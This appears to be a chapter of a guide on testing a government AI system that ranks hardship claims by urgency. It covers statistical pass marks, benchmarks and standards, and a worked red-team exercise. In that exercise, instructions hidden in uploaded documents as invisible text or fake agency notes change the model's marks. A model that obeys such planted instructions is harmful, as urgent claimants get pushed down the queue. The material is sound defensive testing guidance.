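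## Evaluation: testing accuracy and reliability

At the evaluation stage, testers check whether a finished version of the system meets the pass marks set at the design stage. The Digital Transformation Agency covers this work in Statements 26 to 30.

The hardship agency reaches this stage with a repaired system. New text-extraction software recovered the four lost eviction notices, so the model now misses 5 of the 120 urgent validation claims in other languages instead of 9. The gap in miss rates between the language groups has fallen from 4.6 percentage points to just over 1. But the team found the fault and checked the repair on these same claims, so it needs to test the system on different claims to show that it works.

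### Freeze the version

Formal testing starts when the agency gives the system a version number and stops changing it. The frozen version has to include everything that can alter a mark. The version record already lists these parts, so the agency only has to update the entries for the instructions (now version 15) and the text-extraction software (now version 2.9).

The Digital Transformation Agency points out that a system an agency buys may have to be connected to the agency's own environment before formal testing can begin. The hardship agency needs copies of its upload page and its caseworkers' queue, without live claims in them. It should also get the supplier to agree not to update the model during the tests. To check that the model stayed the same, it can run its 200 weekly check claims on the first and last days. If the marks differ by more than they do between two ordinary runs,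 the model may have changed, and the testers should start again.

### Keep testers and test data apart from development

Criterion 91 requires an agency to reduce bias in the testing process itself. The note suggests giving testers and developers some independence from each other, using different data for formal testing, and choosing test subjects who took no part in development. A caseworker who helped define "urgent" will probably find the marks clearer than a colleague would.

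The note also recommends designing test cases from the requirements before anyone builds the system. Testers who write them afterwards can easily end up testing what the system does instead of what it should do. For example, a tester who knows that the software struggles with photographed documents may leave them out as unfair.

The hardship agency's test set has 6,000 claims that nobody has used for development: 4,000 in English and the 2,000 in other languages that the agency set aside earlier. Six hundred of the 6,000 are urgent (400 in English, 200 in other languages). A tester outside the project team keeps the labels, and the supplier never sees them.

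*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports the launch of NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which offers a similar separation on a larger scale. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them as a neutral third party on data it does not release, so nobody can train on the answers. An agency would still need to test on its own cases, because a good result on NIST's data would not show how a model handles hardship claims.

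### Decide what counts as a pass

Criterion 92 requires an agency to define how it will decide whether a test has passed. If the output is a single urgency mark, testers can compare it with the label. Judging the output is harder if it varies between runs or has no single right answer. The note describes three methods for these cases.

In **repeated runs**, testers give the system the same input many times. Suppose ten runs on the validation data show that the model misses 12 urgent claims every time and each of another 14 in half of the runs. It misses 19 claims on average, but a single run could easily miss 16 or 22. If the system processed each claim three times and marked it urgent whenever any run did, it would miss only about 14, but it would also raise more false alarms. The agency keeps to one run per claim in live use, so it decides in advance that the formal test will also count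 only one.

**Comparison with a reference system** helps when no specification defines the right result. The reference can be an earlier version of the system, ordinary software or the people who do the work now. Staff marked each past hardship claim at the time, so the agency can compare the model's marks with theirs. Suppose that of 600 urgent test claims, staff missed 48 and the model misses 24, including 15 that staff also missed. The model catches 33 claims that staff missed but misses 9 that they caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The agency should still read the 9 claims, because the people who made them would have been better off under the old system.

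**Metamorphic testing** checks how the output changes when testers change the input. The rules for the hardship system could include these:

| Change to a claim | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the uploaded documents | The mark stays the same |
| Replace the claimant's name | The mark stays the same |
| Move an eviction date from three months away to three days away | The mark becomes urgent |
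| Remove the only evidence of urgency | The mark becomes not urgent |

Testers can check the first two rules without labelled claims. If they reverse the order of the documents in 1,000 unlabelled claims and 12 marks change, they have found 12 faults without knowing which marks were right. But a system that marked every claim "not urgent" would pass both rules, so the test also needs rules that require a change.

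The method also works for free text. If the system wrote summaries, a reworded claim should produce a summary with the same facts. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests comparing texts with vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Two summaries that differ only in an eviction date, 3 May or 30 May, could have very similar vectors, so testers should check dates and amounts separately.

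### Run the functional tests

People must first check that the tests themselves are correct, consistent and complete (Criterion 95). For instance, someone other than the author of the scoring program could score 50 claims by hand and compare the results. The functional tests then cover more than accuracy:

| Criterion | Test of the hardship system | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 96: correct function, including bias | Run the 6,000 test claims | A miss rate, false-alarm rate or language gap above its pass mark |
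| 97: human control | Caseworkers override 50 wrong marks | A claim stays in the wrong place in the queue |
| 98: explainability | Ask 20 caseworkers new to the system what an unmarked claim means | More than two think it is safe to leave the claim unread |
| 99: calibration | Enter a cut-off of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 | The system accepts it, or rejects it without a clear message |
| 100: logging | Change the instructions in a test copy | The log lacks the person, the time or the version |

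Criteria 95 to 100 are all required. The Digital Transformation Agency also recommends measuring test coverage by tracing each test to a requirement, design feature or risk (Criterion 93), which makes untested risks easy to spot.

Testing every combination of inputs is usually impossible. If hardship claims can come in 10 languages, 6 types of document, 4 file formats, 3 lengths and 2 channels, there are 1,440 combinations. Criterion 94 recommends a strategy for choosing among them, and its note suggests combinatorial testing. One common version tests every *pair* of values, such as Arabic with a photograph, at least once. About 60 claims could be enough here, because each one covers several pairs. This method can miss a fault that appears only when three particular values occur together.

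### What 24 misses in 600 show

The frozen system misses 24 of the 600 urgent test claims, or 4.0%. This is below the 5% limit, but another random sample of claims would have given a slightly different result. One standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson method, uses the observed rate p and the number of claims n:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.04 and n = 600, the limits are 2.7% and 5.9%, or about 110 to 235 misses on 4,000 urgent claims a year. The target allows 200, so the test has not shown that the true miss rate meets the target, although the estimate does.

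| Measure | Test result | 95% interval | Pass mark | Demonstrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 24 of 600 (4.0%) | 2.7% to 5.9% | 5% | No |
| False-alarm rate | 470 of 5,400 (8.7%) | 8.0% to 9.5% | 10% | Yes |
| Gap in miss rate between language groups | 14 of 400 English and 10 of 200 other (1.5 points) | −1.7 to 5.7 points | 3 points | No |

A third of the test claims are in other languages, compared with a fifth of live claims. Weighting to correct for this gives a miss rate of 3.8%, with an upper limit of about 5.8%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The agency has much better evidence that the system has a lower miss rate than its staff, whose rate of 8% is well above that limit.

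To demonstrate the 5% target with 600 urgent claims, the system could miss no more than 19. A larger sample would leave more room. The table shows the most misses that would still keep the upper limit at or below 5%, and how often a system with a true miss rate of 4% would succeed:

| Urgent claims tested | Total claims to label | Most misses allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6,000 | 19 | 17% |
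| 1,825 | 18,250 | 73 | 53% |
| 3,500 | 35,000 | 149 | 80% |

If the observed rate were exactly 4.0%, 1,825 urgent claims would be enough to settle the question. But a system whose true rate is 4% would do worse than that in about half of such tests. For an 80% chance of success, the agency would have to label most of a year's claims, which would take about 5,800 hours at ten minutes per claim.

A system with a lower true miss rate needs a smaller test. If its true miss rate were 3%, it would succeed more than nine times in ten on 1,200 urgent claims. The agency could also use a one-sided limit, arguing that only a high miss rate is a problem. This lowers the upper limit from 5.9% to 5.5%, which is still above the target.

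The language gap is even harder to assess. If the gap stayed at 1.5 points, the agency would need about 1,400 urgent claims in each group to show that it was below 3 points. Only about 800 urgent claims a year arrive in other languages, so the agency would have to wait for more claims or use much older ones to show this before release.

Running the same 600 claims ten times would produce 6,000 marks, but they would still describe only 600 claims. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, NIST has highlighted generalised linear mixed models for analysing AI tests. These models can separate differences between test items from differences between runs, and measure uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods if analysts specify them correctly.

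The agency could have avoided some of this difficulty by writing a more exact pass mark. "At most 5%" does not specify whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the upper end of the interval. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends considering statistical significance but sets no confidence level. A clearer criterion would be "an estimate of at most 5%, with an upper 95% limit of at most 6%", which this system would meet. The agency should not adopt it now just because the system passes. It also needs to set the sample size in advance, because adding claims until the result looks good gives a poor system extra chances to pass.

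### Test load, faults, edge cases and long runs

A system that is accurate on 6,000 tidy test claims can still fail under a heavy workload. Criteria 101 to 103 require tests of speed, safety measures and reliability under difficult conditions.

The **load test** simulates the busiest day the agency can expect. The agency normally receives about 160 claims per working day, but a flood could bring 3,000. Testers send 3,000 claims in eight hours, and the test fails if any claim waits more than 15 minutes for a mark. They also need to check accuracy during the test, in case the software skips long documents when it runs out of time.

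In **fault injection**, testers cause failures on purpose. They cut the connection to the supplier, upload damaged files and fill the log's storage. The worst result is a silent failure. If the extraction software returned an empty page and the model marked the claim "not urgent", nobody would see an error. The system therefore passes only if every affected claim reaches a person.

Testers can easily generate thousands of damaged files. If they submit 3,000 and the system loses none, they can be about 95% confident that it loses fewer than 0.1% of such claims (3 ÷ 3,000). If 5% of real claims, or 2,000 a year, had damaged files, that would mean fewer than two lost claims a year. This estimate holds only for faults like the ones in the test.

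**Edge cases** are rare but possible inputs, such as an upside-down photograph of an eviction notice, a 300-page upload or a claim with two conflicting dates. A random sample will contain few of them, so testers have to create them. They should report these results separately, because including many difficult claims in the overall miss rate would make it look worse than it will be in live use.

A **long run** can reveal faults that build up slowly, such as memory that the software never releases. The hardship system could run for four weeks at normal volume, with the same 200 claims every night. If delays grew or the marks drifted, that would show that something had changed, even if each day's results looked acceptable.

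Reliability needs testing as well as accuracy, because gains in accuracy do not guarantee similar gains in reliability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, discusses research that found that recent advances in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A single average score can hide whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small disturbances and avoids severe errors.

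### Check the law, the code and known weaknesses

Three more required criteria apply to the whole system. Testers must verify that it complies with relevant laws and policies (105) and that its code follows agency and industry standards (106). They must also look for well-known vulnerabilities (107), such as a published flaw in the text-extraction software.

Tools that analyse ordinary code can check the upload page and the queue, but the Digital Transformation Agency warns that they have limitations for AI models. A vulnerability scan also checks only for known weaknesses, so finding new ones is a task for adversarial testers.

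### Try it with real users

Criterion 108 requires trials with a diverse group of users in realistic conditions. The agency validates the system in these trials because the earlier tests cannot show whether caseworkers will use the marks well. In the formal test, 576 of the 1,046 marked claims (55%) were urgent. Staff may start to ignore the marks if they find that almost half are false alarms.

The hardship agency could run a four-week trial with 20 caseworkers from different offices, including new staff and people who use screen readers. They would work on copies of past claims, so a mistake would not delay anyone's payment. The agency would compare how soon they open urgent claims with how soon a group using the present method does.

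The trial also tests the human safeguard that the agency planned at the design stage. Suppose testers place 50 known urgent claims among the unmarked ones, and staff notice 41 (82%) on the day they arrive. If the model misses 160 urgent claims a year and staff catch the same share, about 29 people a year will still wait. But the 95% interval for 41 out of 50 runs from 69% to 90%, so the number could be from 16 to 50. It could be higher still if the planted claims were easier to recognise than the ones the model misses, or if staff paid more attention because they knew it was a trial.

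### Repeat tests after a fix

When developers repair a fault found in testing, the agency has a new version to test. Criterion 109 recommends robust regression testing, and its note suggests running two versions on the same historical data. Comparing their overall scores is not enough. A new version could still miss 24 urgent claims if the repair fixed eight old misses and introduced eight new ones. If the new misses all involved disconnection notices, the repair would have created a problem that the total did not show.

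The test data also lose some of their value once developers have read the 24 missed claims to find out what went wrong, because those claims are now development data. The agency can use the old set for regression tests, but it needs fresh claims for the result that supports release. It could plan for this by splitting its test claims into two sets and keeping one locked, though each smaller set would give a wider confidence interval.

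### China's output test

The Standardization Administration of China sets sample sizes and pass marks for a model's training data and outputs. Its standard requires at least 90% of a model's outputs to be free of 31 types of risk. These are the 29 types that apply to training data, plus seriously inaccurate content and unhelpful content in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

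An appendix of reference methods describes the test. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every language and type of output the service supports, and updates it at least monthly. Each of the 17 risk types concerning core political values and discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 for a software check, which uses tools such as keyword lists and classifiers. The model has to reach 90% in both checks.

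The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. The result therefore applies to the model itself, and a filter that removes bad answers before users see them should not improve the result.

Even a sample of 1,000 cannot reliably separate models close to the pass mark. Suppose 89% of a model's answers to questions of this kind are acceptable. It will give 890 acceptable answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. It needs 900 to pass, which it will reach about one time in six. A model with a true rate of 91% will fail about one time in eight.

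Requiring a second check helps. If the software check used a separate sample and were equally strict, the 89% model would pass both only about 3% of the time. In practice, keyword lists and classifiers overlook some bad answers, so the protection is weaker. Repeated attempts weaken it further, because a provider that drew a new sample after every failure would have about an even chance of passing the manual check within four attempts.

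A model can also pass on average while failing completely on one type of risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on health discrimination, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those. A model that answers all 25 badly but gives acceptable answers to 95% of the others scores about 92.6% and passes. For a risk type with the minimum of 20 questions, the sample will contain only about 10, and failing them all will lower the score by only one percentage point.

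Reporting a result for each risk type would expose this problem, though the samples would be small. Even if all 25 answers in a sample were acceptable, assessors could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 11%. For better evidence on the most serious risks, they could use every question in the bank on those risks instead of a random sample.

The refusal tests draw on two more banks, each with at least 500 questions. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should be able to answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, beliefs, gender and health. With the minimum sample of 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 (95%) from the first and no more than 15 (5%) from the second. Errors are again possible with these smaller samples. A model that truly refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse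 will pass the first test about one time in ten.

The Chinese method is weakest at keeping the final test independent. The standard suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but does not explicitly require a different bank for the final assessment. A provider could tune its model on the same bank that assessors later draw from. The monthly updates reduce this risk only if they add enough new questions. An outside assessor could write 200 fresh questions and compare the pass rates. A score of 96% on the provider's bank and 85% on the new questions would probably mean that the model had learned the bank's questions.

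### NIST's drafts leave the choices to the user

NIST has taken almost the opposite approach to China's. Its outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (July 2025), sets no tests or pass marks because NIST thinks the methods are changing too fast. The outline proposes a common vocabulary and a process for choosing suitable methods. NIST still listed it as an outline on 30 July 2026, and plans to develop it into a full draft and submit that to the US committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI standards.

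The outline treats evaluation as the general term. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals, while testing is one method of evaluation and needs a precise, repeatable procedure. Some goals do not suit such a procedure. The hardship agency can test response times, but it would have to interview or survey claimants to find out whether they feel they were treated fairly.

Before an evaluation starts, the organisation has to decide what it wants to know, how to measure it, how much to spend and how to keep its assessors independent. A mistake at this point can make good test results misleading. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to assess the security of a system but measures only the security of the model, so its findings leave out the infrastructure.

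The outline also calls for test reports to explain what the evaluators could and could not measure, how certain the results are, which conditions affected them and why the evaluators made their main choices. A report on the hardship system would therefore include the 2.7% to 5.9% interval and explain that the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion about the language gap.

A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), turns these ideas into a procedure for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It came out on 7 August and was open for comment until 6 October. An organisation uses the framework to build its own assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what it wants to measure. In the hardship case, an Event could be the run on past claims or the trial with caseworkers, and a Block could be missed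 urgent claims.

Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. The hardship agency could apply them like this:

| Stage | What the agency would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Its main question: how many people in urgent need would wait longer, and who they are |
| Define and construct | The measures, the test claims, the pass marks and the design of the trial |
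| Apply and measure | Who runs the tests, on which version and how many times |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Whether the evidence is strong enough for the planned use, and what the tests left out |

Marks, a risk and compliance adviser, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests. In Marks's experience, organisations can become good at proving they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. The draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target, and recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions.

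However, an organisation can choose easy questions. A supplier could follow all four stages, test only short English claims and report an excellent result. China's fixed numbers make that harder and let a regulator compare services. But meeting them would not have revealed the language gap in the hardship system, because that gap depends on who the system's claimants are. A buyer can combine the two approaches by setting minimum sample sizes and pass marks in the contract and adding tests for the way it will use the system.

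NIST is also working on guidance for particular kinds of test. It invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft about benchmarks for language models and agents. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift usually means how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it.

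### Why a benchmark score is not enough

For off-the-shelf systems, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests testing with standard benchmarks and comparing competing products. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. It is cheap to run and tests every model on the same tasks, so it can help an agency draw up a shortlist.

Benchmark scores have risen very quickly. In October 2023, GPT-4 solved 1.74% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on a later version, SWE-bench Verified. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming that reports both figures, treats such scores as evidence of capability under favourable conditions, but not of reliability in live use.

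The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models can score well by memorising answers, and that benchmarks often overestimate how useful a system will be in changing, real-world conditions. Weak scoring can also inflate results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes a 2024 reanalysis of SWE-bench in which one system's success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4% after successes due to leaked solutions or inadequate tests were removed. That system is now old, but the example shows how much a score can depend on the quality of the test.

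The product people use can also differ from the model testers scored. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that results obtained through an API, a direct connection for software, do not reliably predict how the same provider's chatbot performs. The hardship agency connects through an API, but no supplier's benchmark includes its instructions, documents or extraction software.

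Another problem is that averages can hide failures, as the language gap in the hardship agency's validation data showed. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that benchmark averages can also hide failures among inexperienced users and in settings the benchmark did not include.

AI performance on government work is particularly hard to judge from existing benchmarks. According to *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), only about 30% of benchmarks include realistic simulations or field-like conditions. More than 80% report only whether answers match exactly, and leave out costs and other measures that agencies need. Under exact-match scoring, a missed eviction and a false alarm would count as equal errors.

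## Adversarial testing: what the standards ask and how to run it

The accuracy tests used ordinary claims, and the fault tests used damaged files and broken connections. Neither involved anyone trying to trick the system. Adversarial testers, or red teams, look for inputs that a system will handle badly, and they change their approach when an attempt fails.

### What the standards ask for

The Digital Transformation Agency recommends red teaming in Criterion 104, which describes it as "attempting to break security and privacy measures to identify weaknesses". Agencies must still run the related tests in Criteria 102, 103 and 107, which cover harmful inputs, extreme conditions and known vulnerabilities.

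The Digital Transformation Agency's launch announcement lists "Conduct adversarial testing" as part of the evaluate stage without mentioning that it is optional, which could give the impression that it is required. An auditor should rely on the standard rather than the announcement.

ETSI requires tests before release and recommends that developers and system operators use independent security testers with skills relevant to their AI systems. It also recommends that developers check whether outputs would let someone reverse engineer private parts of the model or its training data, or give users unintended influence over the system. The provisions don't mention red teaming or list attacks that testers must try. A developer could probably meet the testing provision with a vulnerability scan, but would struggle to show from a scan alone that the system can withstand adversarial attacks, which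 ETSI requires separately.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) tests models mainly with banks of risky questions. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, but assessors don't adapt them to the model's replies. The model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that "obviously induce" illegal content, wording that does not cover disguised requests. Providers must also monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. Assessors check this by reading the provider's monitoring documents and logs, not by attempting an attack.

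The table shows which problems the compulsory tests in Australia and Europe, and the Chinese assessment, would be likely to find:

| Problem | Australia | ETSI | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published flaw in the text-extraction software | Yes | Probably | Probably, through code audits |
| A damaged file that makes a claim disappear | Yes | Only if testers try it | No |
| A harmful answer to a blunt question | Probably | Only if testers try it | Yes |
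| A hidden instruction that changes a mark | Only if testers treat it as a harmful input | Only if testers try it | Unlikely |
| A backdoor in a bought model | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if the provider's own inspection is thorough |

The hidden instruction is the most worrying gap for the hardship agency. Under ETSI's standard, finding it depends largely on the testers' skill and curiosity, yet ETSI only recommends using independent, skilled testers.

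### Should red teaming be compulsory?

Teams running late usually drop optional tests first. The people who would suffer from a successful attack, such as claimants pushed down the queue, have no say in that decision. These are good reasons to make red teaming compulsory for a system like this one.

The main objection to adversarial testing is its cost. Suppose two specialists spend three weeks, about 225 hours between them, testing the hardship system. The agency has already spent about 1,000 hours labelling its 6,000 test claims, so the extra work looks affordable, even at a specialist's hourly rate. The same work would be hard to justify for a tool that helps 40 staff find the leave policy in published documents, because someone who tricked that tool would gain almost nothing.

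A compulsory test could also become a formality. "Red teaming" can mean anything from an afternoon of typing rude questions to months of work by specialists. If a standard required it without setting a minimum, agencies could meet the requirement by buying the cheapest exercise sold as red teaming.

A conditional requirement would deal with most of these objections. Red teaming could be compulsory when outsiders supply a system's inputs and can gain from a wrong output, when the system handles sensitive data, or when it can act without approval. Other agencies would record why they left it out. ETSI already allows some flexibility of this kind. Operators must test, but they can consider cost and their tolerance for risk when they choose security controls. An agency could still avoid the red teaming requirement by writing a complacent threat model, so someone outside the project should review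 that document.

### Kinds of attack

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's classification of attacks. They sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. There are four broad goals:

- **Availability:** stop other people from using the system, or slow it down.
- **Integrity:** make the system produce the output that the attacker wants.
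- **Privacy:** obtain confidential information, including details of the model itself.
- **Misuse:** get around restrictions on what a generative model will produce.

The main attacks fit into the lifecycle like this:

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker does | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Data poisoning | Adds or alters training examples | Integrity or availability |
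| Before or during training | Model poisoning | Alters the model's parameters | Integrity or availability |
| Before or during training, then in use | Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour and later supplies the trigger | Integrity |
| After training | Evasion | Makes small changes to an input so that the model misjudges it | Integrity |
| After training | Direct prompt injection | Gives the model instructions that conflict with the developer's | Misuse or privacy |
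| After training | Indirect prompt injection | Puts instructions into material that the model will read | Integrity, availability or privacy |
| After training | Data extraction | Uses outputs to recover training data or other private text | Privacy |
| After training | Model theft | Uses many queries to copy the model or learn its details | Privacy |

The shorter list in the note to Criterion 104 covers poisoning, backdoors, "input attack and evasion", and reverse engineering of the model and data, but not prompt injection. An agency that copied this list into a test plan could easily overlook the attack that matters most to the hardship system.

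Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive systems, which sort or score things, separately from generative ones. The hardship system belongs in both groups, because it uses a language model to sort claims. Its testers should therefore consider both hidden instructions and evasion, such as wording a claim to resemble an urgent one.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. The agency's instructions and the claimant's documents both arrive as text, and nothing in that format reliably separates the two. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

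Red teaming is much less useful against poisoning, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger for a backdoor is unlikely to find it by chance. For this risk, the hardship agency has to rely mainly on its supplier's records.

NIST gives each type of attack a code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. These codes help teams link threats to tests. In June 2025 NIST flagged an error on page x of the report by Vassilev and colleagues, where the index of codes begins, so a team should check for corrections before copying the codes.

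### Set the goals and the rules

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides red teaming of systems built on large language models into 15 steps, from deciding to form a red team to checking the repairs. The 2025 version draws on an exercise in which the institute attacked a system that retrieves documents before it answers. The hardship system, which receives eligibility guidance and uploaded files, has much in common with that system.

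The testers start with the threat model from the design stage. For the hardship system, it gives them four goals:

1. Get a non-urgent claim marked urgent.
2. Get an urgent claim marked not urgent.
3. Obtain another person's data or the agency's instructions.
4. Stop the system from marking claims.

The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to work out the harm first and then the route an attacker would take. Caseworkers should help with this because they may know, for instance, that some claimants pay an agent to prepare their forms, which would give one attacker access to hundreds of claims. If the team decides not to attempt a high-risk attack, the report should still list it.

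Everyone involved then agrees to written rules of engagement, which cover the version under test, the dates, the accounts testers may use, the attacks they may not attempt and the conditions for stopping. The hardship agency tests its frozen version in an isolated copy of its environment, with no live claims and no connection to the real queue. If the team has to turn off alarms or other defences for the test, someone must be responsible for turning them back on.

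The supplier needs to agree too, because its terms may limit the number of queries or forbid attacks. Flooding the supplier's service could also affect its other customers, so for the fourth goal the testers replace the supplier's model with a simple program that returns random marks, then send very large files to the agency's upload page.

The agency also names a person who can stop the test at any hour. Testers must report a serious weakness immediately instead of waiting for the final report. They should stop if a test claim reaches the live queue, because that would mean the isolation had failed.

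### Choose the testers and what they can see

Testers should be independent of the manager responsible for the system, because a developer who spent months building a filter may not try hard to defeat it. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a team that combines knowledge of attacks on AI, conventional security skills and subject-matter expertise. If an agency hires outsiders, the institute suggests a contract that covers confidentiality, security measures, a ban on subcontracting and, where necessary, audits.

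The agency also has to decide how much to tell them:

- In **black-box** testing, testers know nothing about the inside of the system.
- In **grey-box** testing, they know part of it.
- In **white-box** testing, they have full knowledge, including of the defences.

Black-box testing is closest to an ordinary outsider's position, but testers can waste limited time finding out how the system works. A real attacker might have a year, while the testers have three weeks. White-box testing partly makes up for this difference and shows what a well-informed attacker could do.

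The hardship agency can't offer full white-box access, because it doesn't have the model's parameters. It can give testers its own instructions, filter settings and extraction software. The testers work without these in the first week and receive them at the start of the second, and the report separates what they achieved before and after. A weakness they found in the first week is more urgent, because any claimant could find it too.

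### Search widely, then by hand

Automated tools can run thousands of known attacks quickly and repeat them exactly. They are less effective at finding weaknesses specific to one system, and the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that they often report an attack as successful when it has failed. Human testers are slower, but they can follow up an odd result. AI agents can also generate new attacks towards a stated goal and sometimes find ones that experts have missed, but people still need to guide them.

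The institute suggests combining these methods in three steps. Testers first try a wide range of known attacks on the model. They then take the attacks that work and adapt them to the system and its threat model. Finally, they test the adapted attacks on the whole system.

The last step is necessary because other components can block an attack or make it worse. In the hardship system, an instruction that works when a tester types it directly into the model may disappear during text extraction. A filter for suspicious words may catch them in typed text but miss them in a photograph.

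To prepare for leak testing, the agency puts invented people with distinctive details into the examples in the test copy's instructions. If one of those details appears in an output or a log that outsiders can reach, testers know where it came from. The hardship model should return only a mark, but even a mark can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, so testers also check whether they can make the mark depend on one of the invented details.

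### Decide in advance what counts as success

The design document defines a successful attack as one in which a hidden instruction changes a correct mark. The model's marks can vary between runs, so some would change even without a hidden instruction. The testers therefore use only claims that the model marks correctly in five clean runs.

The testers also submit each hidden instruction five times and count the attempt as successful if the mark changes even once. Five runs give them a 67% chance of catching an instruction that works 20% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). This test is stricter than live use, where the system processes each claim once, but someone who prepares many claims could reuse the same instruction.

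Searching for weaknesses and measuring how often attacks succeed are separate tasks. During the search, testers drop methods that fail and concentrate on those that look promising, so the share of successful attempts mostly reflects how they spent their time. To measure the success rate, they need a set of attempts fixed in advance.

The hardship agency plans 300 attempts. The search produced ten methods of hiding or wording an instruction. For each method, testers write 15 instructions to move a claim up the queue and 15 to move one down, and they spread these across languages and file types. Before they start, the agency decides that the system will pass only if the upper 95% bound on the attack success rate is no higher than 1%.

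### Record, repair and retest

In the first round, 9 of the 300 attempts (3%) succeed. Seven of them use text that a person looking at the page can't see. The other two use visible text that looks like a note from the agency.

For each attempt, testers need to record the version of every component, the exact input, the output of all five runs and the time. With these details, developers can reproduce the attack and later check that they have stopped it. The Japan AI Safety Institute also recommends recording whether the people running the system noticed the attack. If testers got nine false marks through and nobody saw an alert, the agency has a monitoring problem as well as a weak filter.

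Developers first try deleting all low-contrast text. This stops the seven invisible instructions, but when the agency reruns its 6,000 test claims, the model misses 30 urgent claims instead of 24 because the filter has also removed faint print from photographed disconnection notices. Vassilev and colleagues describe this kind of trade-off, in which making a system more resistant to attack can reduce its accuracy and fairness.

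The agency changes the software to read an image of each page, so that its input is close to what a person would see. It also revises the instructions so that the model treats uploaded text only as evidence. It decides against sending every suspicious document to a caseworker on the same day, because that would give the attacker the quick reading they wanted. With the two changes, misses return to 24 and the false-alarm rate stays at 8.7%. Reading images is slower, so the agency also repeats the load test.

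The testers then write 300 new instructions, knowing exactly what the developers changed. This time, none of the 300 succeeds.

### What no success in 300 attempts means

If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts, the result is 0.99%, so the hardship system just meets its target. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer, 1%. The bound is one-sided, which suits the question because nobody would object to an unusually low rate.

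A few successes would not rule out passing, but the agency would need a larger test:

| Successful attempts | Attempts needed for an upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Three successes in 300 attempts would give an observed rate of exactly 1%, but an upper bound of about 2.6%.

The test is demanding even for a fairly good system. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 attempts without a success only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it would do so 74% of the time. Repeating the test without repairing the system would make it easier to pass. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of a clean result in one round, but an 18% chance of at least one clean result in four rounds.

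The average also combines ten methods with only 30 attempts each, so the upper bound for any single method is about 9.5%. For instructions that push urgent claims down the queue, which could do the most harm, there were 150 attempts and the bound is 2%. To get a 1% bound for that attack, the agency would need about 300 attempts.

### Why 1% is not a small risk

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

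| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. The agency should therefore report both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. A claimant who can submit one claim a month is a much smaller threat than a business that prepares 500.

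These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a persistent attacker breaks that assumption in several ways, including by learning from failures. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure teaches the attacker enough to add one percentage point, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43%, compared with 10% if the chance stayed at 1% for every attempt.

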